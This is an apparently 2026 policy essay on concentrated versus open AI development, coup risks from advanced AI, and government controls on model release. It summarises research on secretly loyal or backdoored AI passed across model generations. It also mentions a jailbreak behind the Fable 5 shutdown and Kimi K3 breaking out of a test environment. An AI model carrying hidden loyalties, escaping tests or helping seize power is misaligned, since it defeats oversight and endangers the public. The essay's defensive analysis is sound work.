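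Designers could limit this by letting several companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by legally restricting the project's own right to make money, lobby or invest in the media. But the project might later persuade the government to drop these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to offer good access or lose its customers.

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of centralisation very unclear. Their best guess is that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power. They would change their minds if it were impossible to secure several projects or to regulate the race between them, if China were unable to speed up, or if someone designed a central project with reliable checks, which they haven't yet seen. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher may accept more concentrated power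 in return for even a small reduction in that risk.

They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A government can't avoid the need for competence by choosing one arrangement over the other, since if it would manage one project badly, it would probably also regulate several badly.

Hadshar and Davidson dispute that a merger is inevitable, the reason some people give for supporting a well-designed one now. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If training costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. A government that wants control for security reasons can also get much of it through contracts.

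### How a small group could seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine the worst form of abuse. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, but such AI could replace them all.

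They identify three sources of danger:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army or government might use AI that obeys one person even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone might train AI that appears to serve an institution but works for that person.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might have far stronger AI than anyone else.

Secret loyalty to one person could pass through several generations of AI. A chief executive could replace the company's researchers with AI that follows his orders, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until one designed military robots that passed their safety tests and entered service. No other human would need to know about the loyalty until he ordered the robots to act.

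Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe other routes to a coup. A head of state could order openly loyal military systems to seize power. Someone with exclusive access to powerful hacking tools could take over the army's robots, especially if the robots share a flaw. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own force. A group seeking power might not need military AI. It could use superior political advice to win elections and weaken the courts, or hack military communications to convince officers that a coup had already succeeded.

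More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because nobody else intervened. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. That protection weakens if AI systems do the fighting instead of soldiers.

A single project would make most of these routes easier. Outsiders would know too little about the latest methods to find a secret loyalty, and the project's own AI auditors might share that loyalty. No other developer would have comparable systems that could be used to watch for trouble. The government and army would depend on one supplier, so one hidden fault could affect every AI system they used. But several companies could pose similar risks if each chief executive had too much control, so keeping the companies separate is only a partial defence.

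This analysis describes plausible scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In 2025 the three researchers thought hidden loyalties were still basic and easy to discover. The plotters would also need AI that obeyed them reliably, which developers can't yet guarantee, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. That is only partly reassuring, because a badly aligned system might help someone seize power and then take that power for itself.

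### Checks on a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping with coups, technical measures to enforce them, and enough people with the knowledge and power to object. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties. They also want several people to review all the code used to build a model, and developers to record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that others can detect later changes. Outside auditors should see the training data and the model's internals. A test team should try to plant a secret loyalty to see whether anyone catches it.

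They also advise governments to divide control of military AI among several commanders and buy it from several suppliers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has planted a secret loyalty in any one supplier's systems. With a single supplier, that is also the chance that the whole force is compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14%. Using three is safer only if the other two suppliers' systems can and will stop the compromised one. The suppliers also aren't independent if they all design their systems with the same company's AI.

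A determined leader could remove some of these checks. The three researchers reply that many plotters are opportunists who might never try to seize power if it weren't easy, and that some checks can't be removed without other people's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself. This protection would disappear if the government owned the project, because it would then be both the supplier and the customer.

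### Konwinski's objection

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that concentrated power is already a problem. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he thinks that, in the name of safety, we are drifting towards a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who can do advanced research and which questions researchers can study.

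Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly make its model's answers worse when users appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* criticises the new policy for only making the restriction visible. Konwinski thinks the problem was that Anthropic assumed it had the right to decide, and he argues that good intentions "are not a governance system".

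The episode shows that a supplier can change what its customers receive without telling them. It also shows the value of competition, because dissatisfied researchers could complain publicly and take their work to another company, whereas a single project's customers would have nowhere else to go. Governments can also abuse this kind of control. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic itself argued against such control when the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June.

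Konwinski compares AI with the internet, where open protocols let people build new services without the telephone companies' permission. He also argues that safety depends on correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, so more of the best researchers should be able to study the strongest systems. He doesn't want openness regardless of the consequences. He proposes a well-funded research commons, shared by universities, companies and the public, with its own computing power and access to leading models. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook.

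The comparison with the internet is limited because a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pathogen, which a web protocol doesn't. Someone would also have to decide who could join Konwinski's commons and what they could take from it, so it would need some permissions of its own.

### Diffusion can arm a tyrant too

Wide access to AI helps people resist someone who tries to seize power, but it also gives that person access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar address this by proposing different access rules for different capabilities. They would widely share AI that gives political and strategic advice, because the danger comes mainly from one side having much better advice. They would release hacking tools to defenders first, and restrict weapons design while having several public bodies supervise it. They would give both employees and auditors access to AI that can do AI research.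 These proposals support Konwinski's demand for wider participation, but not the release of every model.

Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power. If a government can run a million copies and a citizen can run one, publishing the weights leaves the government with a million times as much AI labour. Amodei has argued that open models merely move power to whoever owns the chips, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an August 2026 article in The Decoder. Chip ownership is already fairly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 63% of the world's cloud capacity, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026).

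Open weights still remove one kind of power, because nobody can secretly change a model that users have already downloaded. The owner of a data centre can refuse to rent out chips, but users can move the model to another data centre. Amodei's objection applies more to releasing weights alone than to Konwinski's proposal, which also includes computing power.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for the opposite policy. If attack is much easier than defence, a few states might deter one another, but deterrence breaks down as more people get the weapon. On this view, a monopoly is the only reasonable option, even though everyone else would depend on the monopolist's goodwill. The argument is strongest for a technology that lets one person kill millions, and it barely applies to models that mostly help people write software or study law.

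### Three arrangements compared

According to TechFeed, the investor Gavin Baker said that society can respond to dangerous AI only by concentrating it in a few hands or spreading it as widely as possible. This leaves out secrecy, which does not depend on how many organisations control AI. Competing companies can all hide their work, and a single public project can let legislators, courts and outside researchers inspect its work.

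| Danger | Several closed laboratories | One audited public project | Universal open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Companies can ban users, but attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards | One set of safeguards covers everyone, but a theft could be very serious | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Accident | Racing may make companies careless, and outsiders may not hear of a fault | There is less domestic pressure to rush, but one fault can affect everyone | More people can find faults, but more people also run the model carelessly |
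| Abuse of power | Rivals limit one another, though each company's leaders may have great power | The danger is greatest here if the auditors are weak | Nobody can cut users off, but people with the most chips gain most |
| Recovery from error | Developers can withdraw a model and customers can switch | The project can fix every copy, but only if it admits the error | Users can repair their own copies, but nobody can recall the rest |

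Even when separate companies develop AI, businesses can depend heavily on a few of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A failure at one of them could therefore disrupt many firms at once. A central project would make such disruption worse unless customers kept another model for emergencies.

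The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks, because he thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory while its staff test a new model. The attack on Hugging Face fits this prediction. But the danger also depends on how easily an accident can be stopped. A laboratory can switch off its own agents, whereas everyone running a publicly downloaded model would have to switch off theirs.

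*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. The work on coups explains this for very advanced AI, but much less fully for a company that sells today's models under ordinary law. Likewise, anyone who opposes releasing a model should be able to say who would misuse it and why existing defences would fail.

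Full openness and full central control can also both be irreversible. A developer can usually release a withheld model later, but there may be nobody who can make it do so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough jump in AI's abilities, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. In that case, a decision to keep the technology closed could be as permanent as a public release.

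### What a central project would need

Supporters of centralisation would have to answer these objections before the project gained much power, because Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring its own rules afterwards. A new regulator isn't enough. Howard warned that a board with the final say over who could build the most powerful AI might itself become the most powerful group in the world. At a minimum, the project would need:

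- **A narrow job.** It would train and test the basic models, but couldn't sell products, lobby or use its best AI for a politician's benefit.
- **Divided control.** No director or president could train, alter or deploy a powerful model alone. Courts, legislators from all major parties and perhaps allied governments would see what it was doing.
- **Auditors with comparable tools.** Auditors can't find a sophisticated secret loyalty with much weaker AI, or rely on AI that may share it.
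- **Powers to compel and to end.** *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests oversight bodies that can demand evidence by subpoena, as well as expiry dates for any authority given to AI systems. The project's own mandate should also expire unless legislators renew it.
- **Checks that others can verify.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends open standards for verifying compliance, so that no single organisation controls the process. Companies could keep the engineering behind them private.

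Outsiders would also need AI that was nearly as good. To stop a leading company from getting too far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If chips and algorithms together increase it 15-fold a year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 10 months. If AI research became ten times as fast, the same gap would be only about one month, but much more could happen in that month. The rule would also spread models that might be dangerous, so the project would have to choose buyers carefully.

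An international coalition could divide control further. Forethought has discussed one based on Intelsat, which began as an international organisation that ran communications satellites as commercial infrastructure. Members could share votes as well as access. This would make it harder for one president to take over the project, though the country that hosted the data centres could still seize them.

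Formal powers over the project may also fail if it no longer depends on other people. A legislature's threat to withhold money works only while the project can't earn enough by itself, and a threat by staff to leave works only while AI can't replace them. The strongest safeguards would therefore leave something essential, such as the supply of new chips or the authority to start a large training run, under other people's control. A government could test these safeguards while the project was still weak, for example by having the oversight body order a halt to a training run and checking that it stopped.

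## Whether a cut-off can be enforced

Only developers within a government's jurisdiction have to follow its rules on open release. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so the United States could not simply order their developers to keep them closed.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed bans

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had done before, according to The Wire China (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The US government had eleven days' notice but no direct power to stop the release.

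*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how American officials threatened Moonshot instead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

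According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had publicly signed the July letter in favour of open weights. The administration later stopped short of restricting the models.

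As Amodei had argued, a ban on using Chinese models would do little against misuse. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted in a Tech Policy Press article, points out that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Defenders would lose a tool like the one Hugging Face used in July. The Tech Policy Press article still argues for restrictions, because mandatory safety reviews have little force if a model that fails them stays available.

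A ban would also disrupt many ordinary businesses. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government might accept that disruption to reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers or deprive Moonshot of revenue, but an attacker's copy of the model would keep working.

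### Where a rule can act

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the answer for export controls is that they can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could act at six points:

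| Point | What a government can do | What escapes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit the sale and rental of advanced processors | Chips that developers already have or can buy elsewhere |
| Training | License or monitor large training runs | Runs in other countries, and cheap changes to existing models |
| Distillation | Help companies block bulk copying of their models' answers | Answers already collected, and copying from open models |
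| Release | Require a test or licence before publication | Earlier releases and developers abroad |
| Hosting | Order websites to remove the files and data centres not to run them | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Use | Punish harmful uses, or forbid businesses to use a model | People whom the police can't identify or reach |

Chips give Washington its strongest influence over developers in China. Chinese companies had been getting access to advanced chips they couldn't import by renting them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some of these rentals. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

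The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to people familiar with the companies, Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months, and its next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027. Suppose an open model is four months behind the frontier when it is released, and the frontier then advances steadily. Just before the next release, the model would be 10 months behind if releases are six months apart and 16 months behind if they are 12 months apart.

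Developers can find ways around a shortage of chips. Z.ai's next flagship, with about 3 trillion parameters, has fallen behind schedule, so in November the company released a model built on an older one with 750 billion. Z.ai claims a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of chip controls may even have helped China catch up, by forcing its companies to build cheaper systems. China did narrow the gap during those years, but nobody knows whether it would have done so faster without the controls.

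Chip limits are also a blunt way to control open release. They slow a Chinese company that plans to keep its model private as much as one that plans to publish it, and they don't affect models that are already public.

Controls on **distillation** work faster but affect less of a model's development. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking such copying mostly affects the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates between flagship models. A shortage of computing power affects the large initial training runs.

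People disagree about how much Kimi K3 owes to distillation. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. Uren notes that Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. If they are right, better defences against copying will delay Chinese models less than American officials hope.

A rule can prevent public copies of a model only until its release, and only the developer's own government can easily enforce such a rule. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people.

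Hosting rules would affect large models more than small ones, because a model that runs on one graphics card needs no data centre. Few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most users depend on a data centre to run it. If American data centres refused to host it, an unskilled attacker might give up or choose a weaker model, but a criminal group could rent hardware in another country.

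### The order that switched off Fable 5

American officials have much more power over a hosted American model. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and both models were offline that day.

The order seems to have started with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* links the order to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to someone in the administration. The Commerce Department issued it in a private letter, which reportedly relied on export law and rules about military intelligence. Under US law, giving a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology can count as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

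Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company doubted that anyone could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, frontier companies could hardly release anything.

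Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But it wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts, and this order did not follow one.

The dispute lasted less than three weeks:

- On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.
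- On 1 July Fable 5 returned with a new filter. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

The order therefore led to a better safeguard, but if Anthropic was right about the other models, the public gained little protection while Fable 5 was offline. The order also influenced OpenAI, which, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

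The legal basis is still uncertain, because using a model on someone else's server may not count as exporting it. The Biden administration had issued a rule on exporting the weights of closed models, but the Trump administration did not enforce it. The June order went further than that rule by restricting access to a service. Just Security also raises the possibility that a foreign adversary could get what it needs from a model's outputs without having the weights.

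The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe other countries learn from such orders not to depend on American AI. At a summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that switching models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers.

The order also gives developers a bad incentive to release their models openly, because it could work only against a company that had kept control of its models. Unless governments also check models before open release, they will put the heaviest burden on the companies that keep control.

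### Weights, papers and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A rule requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint if the material counted as speech.

Research papers clearly count as protected speech under US law, so a rule requiring a licence to publish a training method would be hard to defend in court. In 1979 a US judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

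Weights are harder to classify. People can't read billions of numbers as they would an essay, and most users download a model to run it, so weights look more like a machine than a message. But researchers also share weights to communicate and check results.

Two encryption cases suggest that the First Amendment may give some protection to publishing model weights. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a scientist's encryption source code was speech, but it later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Neither decision settles whether weights are protected, because programmers can't read weights in the same way they read source code.

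Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out the best-known protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. A similar system for weights would need:

- a clear public standard, so that officials can't block a model because they dislike its developer
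- a short, fixed deadline for a decision
- a quick ruling from a court if officials want to block the release
- a duty on the government, instead of the developer, to prove its case

The June order met none of these conditions, though it concerned a hosted service rather than publication. The last condition would matter most for a threshold because it would usually allow developers to publish a model whose test results were inconclusive. A court could allow a longer delay for biological risks if it had evidence that the danger was serious and that the delay would help.

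The First Amendment limits only the government, so a company can withhold its own model for any reason. But the amendment could complicate a government ban on Kimi K3. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad, and people who download foreign weights might claim a similar right.

### The rules in December 2026

None of the three largest AI jurisdictions bans open weights in general.

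| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Voluntary federal review | Risk assessment and testing for models with systemic risk | Security assessment and registration of public services |
| Open weights | Reportedly exempt from the review if an American company made them | Lighter duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk | Registration before some releases abroad |
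| Under discussion | The FRONTIER Act and tighter chip controls | A new compute threshold | Export licences for the strongest models |

In the US, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of the cyber abilities of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for this review. The public therefore can't check what level of ability would worry the reviewers. The review also exempts open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because testing before release matters most for these models. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

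The November 2026 elections will change who writes the federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January, but President Trump can veto its bills, and Democrats have too few seats to override him without Republican votes.

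Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would reportedly let states keep stricter laws, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These changes would give the government more information about dangerous models, but they wouldn't stop anyone from publishing the weights. A business group has asked for more, including a power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

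Congress may act on chips first. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

The EU exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but if a model poses a systemic risk, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which would end a hosted service but not remove weights from people's computers.

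### China's draft export controls

China's leaders have supported open release but have grown more worried about it. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A spokesperson said that terrorists or criminals might otherwise use them against infrastructure and government systems, and that AI should stay under human control (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The government also wants the controls to protect Chinese companies' inventions.

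The draft would require an export licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

- **Compute:** it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
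- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and three other recent Chinese models do.
- **Rank:** it is in the world's top ten on a mainstream measure, such as overall performance, safety or number of uses.

The size condition matters most for now, and a developer could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking condition makes avoidance harder, but it would give officials a lot of discretion because ranking organisations often disagree. A dangerous model could also drop out of the top ten when competitors release better models, without becoming any safer.

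The draft would not cover technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to release powerful models before the rules take effect. It would also not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or API, but running the model on servers abroad would count as an export. Open-source releases could get automatic licences, and if officials grant these without testing the models, the controls will do little to stop dangerous releases. The draft is stricter about tools for cyberattacks and would ban the export of some of them.

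Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The licences and bans were still proposals in mid-November. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly.

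Chinese companies began to change their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. Still, Beijing's draft rules may have limited the release of Chinese weights more than Washington's threats did, because these companies depend on the Chinese government's goodwill.

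### If only some countries keep the line

A threshold can delay public access even if some countries ignore it. The length of the delay depends on how soon a developer outside the agreement can build an equivalent model.

Suppose developers in country A can build a dangerous model now, those in country B in six months and those in country C in 18 months. All of them would publish the weights immediately unless their governments stopped them.

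| Countries that keep the threshold | When the weights become public |
|---|---|
| None | Now |
| A only | After 6 months |
| B only | Now |
| A and C | After 6 months |
| A and B | After 18 months |

If only one of the US and China agreed to restrict frontier models, adding a third country would probably achieve nothing until the other joined. An agreement between the two would probably provide most of the delay even if no other country signed. The delay would be temporary, because better algorithms would help developers elsewhere to catch up. The last country still publishing would also attract users worldwide, which would tempt others to leave the agreement.

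Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that both the US and China are now restricting Chinese models. Washington wants to limit how they enter the US, and Beijing wants to limit how they leave China. But the two policies don't set a common threshold. The US reviews cyber ability, while China's draft policy uses parameter counts and rankings, so a small model that is very good at biology could pass both.

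Verifying an agreement about open release would be easier in one respect than verifying a limit on training. A public release is visible, and foreign testers can examine the model without anyone's permission. The UK's AISI has already tested Kimi K3, which broke out of the institute's test environment. By then it is too late to prevent the release, though, so a useful agreement would need checks beforehand:

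1. Both countries agree on the tests, including attempts to remove the safeguards, and on the result that blocks a release.
2. Testers whom both sides trust examine the model on the developer's own machines, so that they can't take the weights home.
3. The testers record a digital fingerprint of the weights, and anyone can later confirm that the published files are the ones that passed.
4. Governments report large training runs, so that a developer can't hide a model and have someone leak it anonymously.

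The fourth check depends on knowing where the chips are. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, about 12,000 H100 chips would take 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could probably find a data centre of that size. Fine-tuning with 1% as much computing would need only about 120 chips for the same period, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors could therefore watch for new frontier models, but they couldn't reliably detect someone fine-tuning a published model to make it more dangerous.

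Testers would also learn things that the developer and its government want to keep secret, such as how good the model is at cyberattacks. A country might refuse to let a rival's experts near its best model, or suspect those experts of making the tests easier for their own side's models. The two governments could start with tests for biological weapons risks, where Amodei thought China might cooperate because such weapons give neither side much of an advantage.
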